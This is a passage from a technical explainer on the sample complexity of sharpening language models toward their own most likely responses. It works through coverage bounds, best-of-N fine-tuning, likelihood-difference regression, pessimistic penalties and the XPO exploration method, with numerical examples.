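| | Each rule half the time | Majority rule 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov_10 | 0% | 10% |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| Pass@10 | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The second model has clearly lower cross-entropy and is better for anyone who wants one answer, but the first is a better starting point for drawing ten responses and keeping the right one. So the checkpoint with the lowest loss is not always the best one to fine-tune, and Chen and colleagues propose selection methods that compare checkpoints by coverage instead.

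These results concern coverage of the training data, so they help with a later task only if the data contain good responses to it. If the data distribution gives a correct response 10% of the time, coverage of the data carries over to correct responses, but N and the error both become ten times larger. The theorem also does not bound C_cov, which depends on how often the base model gives its own most likely response.

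### A lower bound on the number of samples

Coverage limits every method that learns only from the base model's samples. Huang and colleagues prove this by constructing a class Π of possible base models, each with a coverage coefficient of at most about C. The learner knows the class but not which member of it is the base model. It must produce a model that gives y* more than half the time on a share 1 − ε of prompts. Their theorem states that any learner that can do this for every model in the class needs at least

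m ≳ C · log|Π| / ( ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)) )

samples, where ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". The term log|Π| is the logarithm of the number of models in the class, and it measures how much the learner has to find out. In the construction it is about d · (1 + log(C/ε)), where d is a number of prompts explained below, so the bound comes to about C · d/ε².

The class consists of one easy prompt and d hard ones. The easy prompt appears with probability 1 − ε and always gets the same answer. The hard prompts share the remaining probability ε equally. Each has about C/ε possible answers, one of which is about twice as likely as any other. This most likely answer varies across base models, and independently across hard prompts.

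Let C = 10 and ε = 0.1. Each hard prompt then has 100 possible answers. The favoured one has a probability of 2% and the others have just under 1% each. The coverage coefficient is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9, which is within the limit of 10.

The learner sees the probability of every response it draws, so it recognises the favoured answer as soon as it appears. Until then, each draw eliminates one candidate, and the answers it hasn't seen remain equally plausible. What it learns about one hard prompt doesn't help with another, so it needs on the order of 100 draws for each of the d hard prompts, or 100d in all.

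The learner cannot choose its prompts, however, and nine in ten of those it receives are the easy one. To see about d hard prompts, it has to take 10d prompts. If it must draw the same number of responses for each, it spends most of them on a prompt where one would have been enough:

| | Draws on the easy prompt | Draws on hard prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 draws for every prompt | 900d | 100d | 1,000d |
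| Stop as soon as the answer is certain | 9d | 100d | 109d |

These figures are orders of magnitude. In the proof, the hard prompts have a total probability of 16ε, because a learner that is allowed to fail on a share ε of prompts could otherwise ignore them.

The example also explains the 1/ε² in the bound. One factor of 1/ε is there because an average of C allows a share ε of prompts to have waits as long as C/ε. The other is there because only a share ε of the samples go to those prompts. Early stopping removes the second factor. For learners that may stop early, Huang and colleagues prove a separate lower bound on the average number of samples:

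E[m] ≳ C · log|Π| / ( ε · (1 + log(C/ε)) )

Both bounds are close to the best possible. SFT-Sharpening matches the first up to logarithmic factors when δ is a constant, and a version with early stopping does the same for the second.

The number of samples these bounds require depends on how extreme the hard prompts can be. Huang and colleagues also prove a version that limits the root mean square of the wait (the square root of the average of 1/p²), which gives very long waits more weight than a plain average does. With that limit set at 10 and ε still at 0.1, a hard prompt can have only about 32 possible answers, and the number of samples required with a fixed number of draws per prompt falls from about 1,000d to about 320d.

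Fu and colleagues state a similar bound the other way round, as a minimum failure rate for a learner with n samples:

failure rate ≳ √( C_cov · log|Π| / n )

On this bound, halving the failure rate takes four times as many samples, as in the theorem of Huang and colleagues. But there is a problem with the definition of failure used in this bound, which counts a prompt as a failure if the trained model gives its own most likely response at most half the time. A model that gives the same reply to every prompt would never fail by that definition, and it can be built without any samples. The bound makes sense if the target is the base model's most likely response, as it is for Huang and colleagues.

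### What a worst-case bound leaves open

The lower bound shows that some class of models needs this many samples to sharpen, but not that every base model with the same C_cov does. In the earlier mixture of easy and nearly hopeless prompts, seven draws per prompt were enough for 98% of the prompts, despite a C_cov of about 10,000. The learner still has to train on what it finds, but it needs far fewer than half a million draws per prompt.

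Real benchmarks may partly resemble the hard case. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model solved a few problems only once or three times in 1,024 draws. When the number of draws needed varies this much, using a fixed number per problem is wasteful. Those counts are for correct answers, though, and nobody has shown that the number of draws needed to get y* follows the same pattern.

The construction's least realistic feature is that the favoured answer to each hard prompt is independent of all the others, so the learner has to search for each from scratch. Mathematical problems share methods, and a model that learns to solve one by induction may do better on the next. When a class has this kind of structure, the learner can use responses it has seen to learn about those it has not, and the number of samples may depend on the complexity of the structure instead of on C_cov. Huang and colleagues prove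 that this happens for one simple class when the learner explores deliberately.

Exploring freely is not enough without such structure. Even if a learner could look up the base model's probability for any answer, it would still have to check about 50 of the 100 answers to each hard prompt, on average, to find the favoured one. Huang and colleagues therefore expect the dependence on C_cov to remain in the worst case even when such lookups are allowed.

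## Learning only from the base model's samples

SFT-Sharpening and the basic version of RLHF-Sharpening both collect all their responses from the base model before training starts, so the lower bound above applies to both. SFT-Sharpening trains the model to imitate the best response collected for each prompt, while basic RLHF-Sharpening trains it on pairs of responses, fitting the difference in their likelihoods.

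### Imitating the best of N draws

SFT-Sharpening picks the most likely of N responses to each of n prompts, then uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the picked responses to choose a model from a class Π of candidates. The fine-tuning doesn't use the other N − 1 responses to each prompt or any of the likelihoods.

The winner of N draws is random, so the trained model imitates a distribution over winners, written π_BoN here. If the base model gives y* with probability p, the winner is y* with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Otherwise, the winner is the most likely response among those drawn. With three responses of probability 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best of five draws is the first response 92% of the time.

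Best-of-N picks its response from N draws, and a response of probability p appears among them with probability at most Np. Best-of-N therefore can't multiply any response's probability by more than N. With N = 50, which Huang and colleagues used in their experiments, a y* of probability one in 10,000 rises to at most 0.5%. They also fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on MATH with N set to 10, 25 and 50, and larger values gave modestly higher likelihood and accuracy.

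### Too few prompts or too few draws

The guarantee for SFT-Sharpening assumes that Π contains π_BoN. Write N as N* · ln(2/δ). Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the trained model π̂ satisfies

P_x[ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≤ 1 − δ ] ≲ log(|Π|/ρ) / (δn) + C_cov / N*

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The left side is the share of prompts on which sharpening has failed, and the goal is to bring it down to ε.

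The term log(|Π|/ρ)/(δn) accounts for the error from training on too few prompts. It comes from a standard result about maximum likelihood, which says that the average squared Hellinger distance between π̂ and π_BoN is at most 2 · log(|Π|/ρ)/n. The squared distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over responses, where p and q are the two models' probabilities. If best-of-N gives y* with probability at least 1 − δ/2 on some prompt, but the trained model gives it with probability at most 1 − δ, then the squared distance on that prompt is at least (√δ − √(δ/2))², or about 0.086δ. When the average squared distance is small, this can happen on only a small fraction of prompts.

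The term C_cov/N* accounts for prompts where N draws may be too few to find y*. The number of draws a prompt needs grows as 1/p, so no single N is enough for every prompt. The proof therefore provides no guarantee for prompts where 1/p exceeds N*, which are at most a fraction C_cov/N* of all prompts. On every other prompt, all N draws miss y* with probability at most δ/2.

Setting each term to about ε/2 gives the two numbers the learner has to choose:

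n ≈ log(|Π|/ρ) / (δε) prompts, and N ≈ C_cov · log(1/δ) / ε draws per prompt

Their product is the sample complexity:

m ≈ C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δε²)

Halving ε doubles both the number of prompts and the number of draws per prompt, so it requires four times as many samples. Apart from logarithms and a factor of 1/δ, this sample count matches the lower bound. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the 1/δ is necessary, but it matters little if the aim is to make greedy decoding work, because δ can then be just under 1/2, which makes the factor about two.

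For example, suppose C_cov = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.4, ρ = 0.05 and the class has 1,000 candidate models. With the constants from the proof, the learner needs about 11,500 prompts with 322 draws each, or 3.7 million responses in total.

A real network has far more than 1,000 candidates. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^(112 billion) possible settings, which makes log|Π| about 78 billion. The formula would then give some 90 trillion prompts. Bounds that count models this way are usually far too large for neural networks, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of samples scales than for predicting how many a training run needs.

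### Stopping when the answer is clear

Drawing 322 responses to every prompt is wasteful if most prompts are easy. The adaptive variant of SFT-Sharpening, also due to Huang and colleagues, stops after k draws on a prompt if

k · (highest probability seen so far) ≥ ln(2/δ)

With δ = 0.4, the threshold is 1.61. If the best response so far has probability 0.5, the learner stops at the fourth draw. If the best has probability 0.01, the learner continues to the 161st draw unless it draws a more likely response before then.

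The rule never stops too early. No response is more probable than y*, so if y* has probability p, stopping takes at least ln(2/δ)/p draws. By then y* has appeared with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The rule doesn't run on for long either, since the average number of draws is at most (1 + ln(2/δ))/p when y* is unique. Averaged over prompts, this is (1 + ln(2/δ)) · C_cov, without the factor of 1/ε that a fixed N requires. The total becomes

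E[m] ≈ C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δε)

In the numerical example, the saving is a factor of about 25:

| | Prompts | Draws per prompt | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed N | 11,500 | 322 | 3.7 million |
| Early stopping | 5,800 | 26 on average | 150,000 |

The number of prompts halves because early stopping finds y* reliably on every prompt, which leaves the whole error allowance ε for the fine-tuning step.

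Ties make the rule less efficient. Suppose 100 responses tie for likeliest, each with probability 0.5%. About half of all draws are then as good as possible, but the rule still takes 322 draws because it uses the probability of one response rather than the total for all 100. The theorem therefore uses a stricter coverage coefficient, the average of 1 divided by the probability of a single likeliest response.

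Nearly hopeless prompts are a worse problem, because the rule sets no limit on how many draws they get. In the earlier mixture of easy and nearly hopeless prompts, each nearly hopeless one would take at least 1.6 million draws, which adds at least 16,000 to the average per prompt. A cap on the number of draws would avoid this, but the learner would have to choose it without knowing how many such prompts there are.

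### Fitting likelihood differences

RLHF-Sharpening has a different target, the optimum of the penalised objective:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If the base probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the top response rises to 0.47 at β = 1 and to 0.92 at β = 0.1.

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, but a comparison of two responses avoids it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

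β · log[ π_β(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ] = log π_base(y | x) − β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. If one subtracts the equation for a response y′ from the equation for y, it cancels. Huang and colleagues turn the result into a regression. The learner draws two responses, y and y′, to each prompt and picks the model in Π that minimises the sum over prompts of

( β · log[ π(y | x)/π_base(y | x) ] − β · log[ π(y′ | x)/π_base(y′ | x) ] − [ log π_base(y | x) − log π_base(y′ | x) ] )²

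The loss adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training on pairs of responses that people have ranked, by replacing the ranking with an exact difference in log-likelihood.

In the example with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first two responses differ in log-likelihood by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. At β = 0.1, the model fits this pair exactly if it multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^2.9, or about 18. The second and third responses have the same log-likelihood, so the model fits that pair by leaving their ratio unchanged.

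The method optimises a reinforcement learning objective, but it is closer to curve fitting than to what most people mean by reinforcement learning, because the data are fixed and the model being trained never generates anything. Researchers call this setting offline reinforcement learning.

The data also contain no noise. The base model's log-probabilities are exact, so π_β has zero loss on any set of pairs, and so does whichever model the learner picks. All the remaining error comes from other candidates that fit the sampled pairs perfectly but behave differently from π_β on responses outside the data.

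### What the regression costs

The theorem for this method has more conditions. The class Π must contain π_β. Every model in it must have a concentrability of at most C_conc, which is the quantity C_π from the previous section. A second limit, C_loss, restricts how far a candidate can push down the probability of responses the base model gives: the average of (π_base/π)^β over the base model's responses must be at most C_loss. Finally, on every prompt the likeliest response must be at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other. With β of order γδε, the method then needs

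m ≈ C_conc · log³(C_loss · |Π|/ρ) / (γ²δ²ε²)

samples, ignoring further logarithmic factors. The two guarantees compare as follows:

| | SFT-Sharpening | Regression on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | about C_cov · log(1/δ)/ε | 2 |
| Number of prompts | about log(\|Π\|/ρ)/(δε) | half of m |
| Coverage needed | of y* | of every model in Π |
| Margin needed | none | γ on every prompt |
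| Dependence on δ | 1/δ, up to a logarithm | 1/δ² |
| Use of likelihoods | to pick the winner | as the values to fit |

SFT-Sharpening needs many draws for the same prompt because it trains on the best of them. The regression needs only two because each pair gives an equation that the right model must satisfy, whether or not the pair contains y*. If y* has probability 0.01, only about 2% of pairs contain it, so the learner has to infer what probability to give y* mostly from pairs that don't.

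Huang and colleagues call the dependence on C_loss fairly mild because it is only logarithmic. That seems generous for long responses, because their theorem takes C_loss to be at least the number of possible responses, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to response length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens, the logarithm is about 11,500, and the bound cubes it, which gives about 1.5 trillion. The bound also cubes log|Π|, which appears only to the first power in the bound for SFT-Sharpening. They say that their guarantee may be pessimistic and that it would be interesting to lower it to the level of SFT-Sharpening.

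### Why near-ties matter only to the regression

Suppose the base probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The best of five draws is still the top response 87% of the time, because that response is selected whenever it is drawn, however small its lead. But π_β at β = 0.1 now gives it a probability of only 41%, down from 92%. To reach 87%, β would have to fall to about 0.011.

The regression also has to be more accurate when the lead is small. Its proof first bounds the shortfall in average self-reward, compared with a model that always gives y*:

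shortfall ≲ √( C_conc · log³(C_loss · |Π|/ρ) / n ) + β · log C_conc

Every response other than y* has a self-reward at least ln(1 + γ) lower than that of y*, or roughly γ lower when γ is small. A model that fails on a share ε of prompts gives other responses at least δ of the time on each of them, so its average self-reward falls short by at least about γδε. To rule out such a model, the learner has to bring the shortfall below γδε. The bound on the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the sample complexity contains a factor of 1/(γδε)². If the probabilities of y* and the next most likely response change from 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.34 and 0.33, γ falls from 0.33 to 0.03 and the number of samples in the bound rises about 120-fold.

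Language models often produce near-ties, such as two responses that differ by a comma, and users would rarely care which one they got. A small margin therefore requires more samples in large part because the definition of a sharpened model doesn't count the second-best response, however close it is. If the regression were judged only by average self-reward, it would need no margin.

A more general version of the theorem accepts near-ties but doesn't remove the problem. Each accepted response's probability can fall short of the highest by only a fraction well below γδε. With δ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, that fraction is at most about 4% of γ, the margin that separates the accepted responses from the rest. Real likelihoods would have to form a tight cluster with a clear gap below it.

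The required β is also far from what people use. If γ = 0.1, δ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, then γδε is 0.004, which corresponds to raising base probabilities to a power of about 250, whereas the power-sampling experiments used a power of 4. At a power of 250, a response whose log-probability is 10 below that of y* would have to be 2,500 below it. Ordinary training seems unlikely to fit such a target accurately.

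### How a perfect fit can go wrong

The loss compares responses only in pairs, so a change that affects all the sampled responses equally doesn't alter it. This is why the regression needs coverage of every candidate model.

Suppose the base model again has probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, except that one millionth of the probability moves to a fourth response, a string of gibberish. At β = 0.1, the correct target gives the first response 92% and the gibberish almost nothing. A second candidate model divides the target's probabilities for the three normal responses by 20 and gives the remaining 95% to the gibberish. This leaves the ratios among the normal responses unchanged, so the loss on any pair of them is zero, as it is for the correct target. With 10,000 training pairs, there is a 98% chance that the gibberish never appears. In that case, the loss can't distinguish the candidate from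 the correct target.

This candidate's concentrability is about 900,000, although C_cov is only 2.5. Keeping such candidates out of Π would solve the problem, but nobody can inspect a neural network's possible settings one by one. If such candidates remain in Π, the learner needs enough samples for the gibberish to turn up.

SFT-Sharpening doesn't have this weakness because its loss depends on the probability of each winning response, not on a difference. Dividing those probabilities by 20 lowers the log-likelihood by 3 per training example, so the loss immediately favors the correct candidate over the gibberish one.

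### What pessimism could repair

The KL penalty only weakly discourages rare responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, examine this weakness in DPO with human preference data. They argue that the problem comes partly from the algorithm rather than the data, because a learner can be pessimistic, scoring a candidate model lower the more poorly the data cover its responses.

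Their method does this with a second penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which equals the concentrability C_π up to constants. The gibberish candidate's KL divergence from the base model is about 13, so its KL penalty at β = 0.1 is 1.3. A χ² penalty with the same weight would be about 90,000.

In code the change is one line. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π/π_base, the new method uses z + log z. Dividing the probabilities of all sampled responses by 20 changes the differences in z, so it no longer goes unnoticed. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that about

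n ≈ C_π* · log|Π| / ε²

ranked pairs are enough to come within ε of the average reward of any chosen comparison model π*, leaving out factors that depend on the range of rewards. Only the coverage of π* matters, not that of every model in Π. If π* always gives y*, its concentrability is C_cov.

This is the basis for the hope that pessimism could replace C_conc with C_cov in the sharpening theorem. The authors of the sharpening theorem expect it to work but do not prove it, and several things could get in the way:

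- The guarantee concerns average reward, so converting it into a guarantee about y* would still require a margin.
- The best choice of β depends on the coverage of π*, which the learner doesn't know. With a default choice, the number of pairs grows with the square of C_π*.
- The stronger penalty limits how sharp the target can be. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimum can raise a response's probability by a factor of only about 1 + R/β, compared with up to e^(R/β) under a KL penalty alone. Lifting a one-in-a-million response to near certainty would take a β about a million times smaller than R.

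The omitted factors include one that is exponential in the reward range, which would be enormous for log-likelihoods that span hundreds of units. This obstacle is probably less serious for sharpening, because the factor comes from the statistical model of how people rank responses, and a sharpening learner has direct access to the rewards.

A simpler fix would be to add an ordinary supervised loss to DPO, which would rule out the gibberish candidate above. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that this doesn't give the same guarantee in general unless the model class is convex, and classes of language models are not.

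Pessimism can also work with a KL penalty alone. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) study a learner that sees a prompt, one response and a noisy reward. The learner estimates each response's reward, subtracts a margin for uncertainty and optimises the penalised objective with these lower estimates. The number of samples then grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and depends only on coverage of the optimal model. They prove a nearly matching lower bound, so some dependence on that coverage is unavoidable. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise describes coverage of the optimal model as necessary and sufficient in this setting.

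The 1/ε rate is consistent with the 1/ε² lower bound for sharpening because the two results define ε and measure coverage differently. In Zhao and colleagues' work, ε is the shortfall in the penalised objective rather than a share of prompts. Their lower bound also uses coverage on the worst prompt, whereas C_cov is an average over prompts. In the earlier construction with one easy prompt and many hard ones, coverage on the worst prompt is about C/ε, which accounts for the missing factor of 1/ε.

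In another result, the coverage factor disappears from the bound, even without pessimism, for penalties with enough curvature, a family that includes χ² but not KL. But the bound still grows as 1/β, and to give y* most of the probability under a χ² penalty, β has to shrink roughly in proportion to y*'s base probability. For sharpening, the bound would therefore still be large when the base model rarely samples y*.

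### What the discarded likelihoods are worth

Huang and colleagues note that SFT-Sharpening may ignore useful information in the self-reward. From a batch of 50 responses, it keeps only the one with the highest self-reward and discards all 50 exact self-reward values. The regression uses the difference between the two values in each pair of responses, yet its guarantee is worse than SFT-Sharpening's.

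A small example shows that those numbers can still be valuable. Suppose a response consists of 20 yes-or-no tokens. At each position, the base model favours one value with probability 0.6, independently of the other positions. The learner knows all this but not which values the model favours. The most likely response has the favoured value at every position and has probability 0.6^20, so drawing it takes about 27,000 samples on average.

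The likelihood of a response shows how many favoured values it contains, so a pair of responses shows the difference between their counts. Each pair rules out many of the 2^20 possible patterns, and fifteen pairs, or 30 responses, are enough to identify the right one with more than 99% probability. The learner can then work out y* without having drawn it.

The theorem for the regression gives a bound far above the 30 responses that would be enough. The bound scales with C_conc, which is about 58 million at β = 0.1 if Π contains one sharpened model for each possible pattern. C_conc is this large because one of those models favours, at every position, the value that the base model disfavours.

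Part of the saving comes from the simple structure. Even without the likelihoods, a learner could find the pattern with 99% probability from about 260 ordinary responses by counting how often each value appears at each position. Using the likelihoods cuts that to 30 responses.

Real language models don't have such a convenient structure, and in the worst case likelihoods don't help. The lower bound holds even if the learner uses every likelihood it observes, and SFT-Sharpening nearly matches the bound using likelihoods only to rank responses. The regression can do better only if the sampled responses carry information about the unsampled ones. Even then, the base model may never produce the responses the regression needs, which is a reason to choose samples deliberately.

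### When the architecture cannot hold the sharpened model

Both theorems assume realizability, meaning that Π contains the target, which is π_BoN for SFT-Sharpening and π_β for the regression. The assumption is standard in learning theory, but Huang and colleagues construct a simple model that has no sharpened version in the same architecture.

In the paper's example, the model writes two tokens from a vocabulary of, say, 1,000. The first is token 1 or token 2, each with probability close to 1/2. After token 1, the second token is uniformly random. After token 2, it is almost always token 1. The most likely response, y*, is therefore "2, 1", with a probability of nearly 1/2, and no other response has more than about 0.05%. This is an easy case by every earlier measure, with a C_cov of about 2 and a very large margin. Seven draws include y* 99% of the time.

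But the architecture represents tokens 1 and 2 by the same features at the first position, so it must give them equal probability whatever its weights are. Any model in the class therefore starts with token 2, and so produces "2, 1", at most half the time. Even fine-tuning on perfect data can't exceed this limit. Best-of-N at the time of use can, because it doesn't have to store its result in a model.

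If responses had only one token, this kind of model could always represent its own sharpened version, because multiplying all its weights by 1 + 1/β raises every probability to that power. The difficulty starts with the second token, because the right probability for the first then depends on what can follow it. Tomihari and Sato give the exact correction. Suppose a and b are two candidates for the next token, and α = 1 + 1/β. Relative to raising each token's probability to the power α, sharpening whole responses multiplies the odds of a over b by

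exp( (1 − α) · (H_a − H_b) )

H_a and H_b are the Rényi entropies of order α of the possible continuations of a and b, respectively. They measure how widely the continuations spread. The trained network would have to compute or approximate such quantities without generating the continuations.

A transformer is much more flexible than the model in the counterexample, and sharpening doesn't require it to skip any reasoning. Huang and colleagues distinguish best-of-N, which runs many independent attempts, from step-by-step working, where each step depends on the one before. Theoretical work suggests that step-by-step working can't in general be trained into a model's weights. After SFT-Sharpening, the model can still write out its working, so training only has to replace the repeated attempts.

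The best evidence on realizability in practice is indirect. Tomihari and Sato reverse the direction of a KL divergence in the RLHF-Sharpening objective to get their fine-tuning method, which has the same target as the regression but learns it by imitation. Their fine-tuned model matched the slow sampler at a low temperature, so the architecture doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle at a power of 4. But the regression theorem assumes that the model class can also represent the target at powers in the hundreds.

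## Deliberate exploration and the saving it can bring

On average, exposing the gibberish candidate from the previous section takes about a million draws from the base model. A learner that chooses its own samples can instead generate the doubtful response and look up its score.

Huang and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF-Sharpening that works this way. Its guarantee uses a measure of the model class in place of C_cov and C_conc. This measure can be small even when the base model almost never gives y*.

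### Optimism

Reinforcement learning theorists call the underlying rule "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The learner acts as if the best situation consistent with its data were the real one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, response A has scored 5, and nobody has tested response B. B might score 10, so the learner tries it. If B scores 8, the learner has found a better response, and if B scores 2, it has used only one sample and never needs to try B again.

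With a million unrelated responses, this rule amounts to testing all of them. It saves samples only when one response's score limits what the others' scores can be.

### XPO step by step

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, turned this rule into a training method for language models, called XPO. Their version learns from people's or another model's preferences between pairs of responses. The version for sharpening uses exact self-rewards instead. It begins with the base model as its current model and repeats three steps:

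1. Draw a prompt x, a response y from the current model and a response y′ from the base model.
2. Look up the self-rewards of both responses and add the pair to the data.
3. Make the current model whichever π in Π minimises the loss below over all the pairs so far.

α · Σ log π(y′ | x) + Σ ( β · log[ π(y | x)/π_base(y | x) ] − β · log[ π(y′ | x)/π_base(y′ | x) ] − [ log π_base(y | x) − log π_base(y′ | x) ] )²

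After T rounds, the learner keeps the model that does best on the penalised objective, which it can estimate from held-out samples.

The squared term is the regression from the previous section. The new term, with weight α, is the exploration bonus, which favours models that give the base model's responses a low probability. The paper's printed algorithm has a minus sign before the squared term, which would favour models that fit the scores badly. The proof uses a plus sign, as above, with a different scaling. The slip probably comes from the original XPO, which has a log-likelihood in that position, where the minus sign is correct because the loss is minimised.

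It is not obvious why making the base model's responses less likely should count as optimism. The reason lies in the equation for the target model:

β · log[ π_β(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ] = log π_base(y | x) − β · log Z(x)

The last term, β · log Z(x), cancels in the regression, but it is also the highest value that the penalised objective can reach on prompt x. If π(y′ | x) falls for a response y′ from the base model while its self-reward stays fixed, β · log Z(x) must rise for the equation to hold. So among models that fit the observed differences equally well, the bonus selects one that implies the highest achievable value. A model that gives ordinary responses little probability must give other responses more, which is right only if some of those are better.

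The gibberish candidate fits pairs of normal responses perfectly and makes those responses 20 times rarer, so its bonus is higher by α · ln 20, or about 3α, per pair. XPO therefore adopts it. In the next round, the current model produces the gibberish with probability 95%, and the learner looks up its self-reward. The candidate implies that the gibberish scores between 1.6 and 1.9 higher than a normal response, but the gibberish actually scores about 13 lower. The squared error on this one pair is about 210. Unless α is large, this error outweighs the bonus, and the learner drops the candidate after one deliberate sample instead of about a million ordinary ones.

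Drawing y′ from the base model also matters. Xie and colleagues note that if both responses come from the current model, the learner can fail to explore when β is small, even if the base model has good coverage. One likely reason is that a sharp model tends to give the same response twice, and the learner gains no information from comparing identical responses. Their guarantee also covers drawing the second response from other sources, such as a random mixture of all the earlier models.

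With α set to zero, the method samples from the current model but does not seek out untested responses. Training of this general kind can even lose the coverage it started with. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a basic reinforcement learning method.

### How often a model class can be surprised

XPO wastes a round when its current model fits all the earlier pairs but is wrong about the responses it now generates. The sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC) limits how often this can happen. Let r be the self-reward and π_t the model in round t. The model's error on a pair is

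err_t(x, y, y′) = β · log[ π_t(y | x)/π_base(y | x) ] − β · log[ π_t(y′ | x)/π_base(y′ | x) ] − [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ]

and the coefficient is

SEC(Π) = max over π_1, …, π_T in Π of Σ_t ( E_t[err_t] )² / max( λ, Σ_{i<t} E_i[err_t²] )

Here E_i is the average over prompts, responses y from π_i and responses y′ from the base model. The numerator measures π_t's error on its own responses. The denominator is π_t's total squared error on pairs drawn using the earlier models, and the constant λ keeps it from getting too close to zero. A term is large only when π_t has a small error on those earlier pairs and a large error on its own responses. The SEC is the largest possible sum of these terms over any sequence of T models.

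A response like the gibberish can cause only about one surprise, because once one model has produced it often, the denominator is large for any later model that misjudges it. But if every response has its own unrelated score, each can cause a surprise, and the SEC can be as large as the number of responses.

Xie and colleagues also prove that the SEC is at most about log T times a quantity called coverability:

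min over μ of max over π in Π, x and y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Concentrability compares each model with the base model, while coverability compares each model with the single distribution μ that best covers the whole class. If the class contains only the correct target and the gibberish candidate, its concentrability is about 900,000, but its coverability is at most 2, since μ can be the average of the two models. By the same argument, coverability can't exceed the number of models in the class, though this limit is too large to be useful for a neural network with billions of weights.

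### The guarantee for sharpening

The theorem assumes that Π contains π_β, that the likeliest response has a margin of γ on every prompt, and that every log-probability under the base model lies between −R_max and 0. XPO then produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model from

m ≈ SEC(Π) · log(|Π|/ρ) / (γ²δ²ε²)

samples. This short form leaves out a factor of R_max² · log²(|Y|/δ), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. The formal version of the theorem includes it.

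The proof starts from a bound on how far the best of the T models falls short of the optimum of the penalised objective:

shortfall ≲ R_max · √( SEC(Π) · log(|Π|T/ρ) / T )

The bonus keeps the learner from underestimating what is achievable, so any remaining shortfall must come from errors about the responses it generates, and the SEC limits those errors. The shortfall equals β times the KL divergence from π_β to the learned model. If that divergence is at most δε/12, the learned model can differ from π_β on y* for only a small share of prompts.

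It remains to make π_β itself sharp. The theorem does this by setting

β = γ / (2 · log(2|Y|/δ))

so that even if every other response trailed y* by only the margin γ, all of them together would have a probability of at most δ/2. The factors of γ² and log² in the sample count both come from this choice of β.

The omitted factor is very large for long responses. In the earlier example of 1,000-token responses, log|Y| is about 11,500, and R_max is at least that large because the rarest of |Y| responses has a probability of at most 1/|Y|. The omitted factor is therefore at least 10^16. With γ = 0.1, the target raises base probabilities to a power of about 230,000.

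However, those factors grow only as the fourth power of response length, whereas C_cov can grow exponentially. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, XPO's bound is lower than SFT-Sharpening's if C_cov is more than about 4 × 10^18 times the SEC. For a y* of 1,000 tokens, C_cov reaches 10^18 when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.96. When the base model produces y* reasonably often, SFT-Sharpening has a much better guarantee.

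Using exact self-rewards is essential here. The original guarantee for XPO contains a factor of e^(2R_max), because a preference between two responses gives very little information when one is much better than the other. With R_max above 11,000, that factor would make the bound useless. Huang and colleagues remove the factor by adapting the proof to exact rewards.

### Linear models

The SEC is useful only if someone can show that it is small. Huang and colleagues do this for linear softmax models, which have the form

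π_θ(y | x) ∝ exp( ⟨φ(x, y), θ⟩ )

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe the response and are known to the learner. The parameters θ are d weights, and ⟨φ, θ⟩ is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. As vectors, φ has length at most 1 and θ has length at most B. These models compute the probability of a whole response with a single formula, so they are much simpler than a language model that works token by token.

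In such a class, the error err_t is a linear function of the d feature differences and the difference in reward. A model that fits the old pairs can be badly wrong about a new pair only if the new pair points in a direction the old ones barely covered. There are only about d such directions, and the SEC is at most about d · log(T + 1).

As in the earlier case of one-token responses, multiplying θ by 1 + 1/β gives the sharpened model. For the class to contain it, the result must still have a length of at most B. If θ* denotes the base model's weights, the theorem requires

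‖θ*‖ ≤ γB / (3 · log(2|Y|/δ))

XPO then needs a number of samples that is polynomial in d, B, log|Y|, 1/γ, 1/δ and 1/ε. C_cov does not appear.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which deliberate exploration makes an exponential difference. It has one prompt, and the responses are points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, each at least 1/4 from every other. The number of responses grows exponentially with d. Each response's features are its coordinates, and θ* is the point y*. The likelihood of a response is proportional to e raised to its inner product with y*. That inner product is 1 for y* and at most 1 − 1/32 for any other response, so y* is the most likely response by a margin of at least 3%.

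No response is more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as another, so y* has a probability of at most 7.4/|Y|, and C_cov is exponential in d. With d = 20, there can be hundreds of billions of responses. SFT-Sharpening needs exponentially many samples because best-of-N seldom finds y* unless N is exponential in d, while XPO needs only polynomially many.

### What the example separates

Huang and colleagues present this as a case where methods that don't explore, such as SFT-Sharpening, need exponentially many samples. But a short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that ordinary samples from the base model contain everything the learner needs. The difference in self-reward between two responses is

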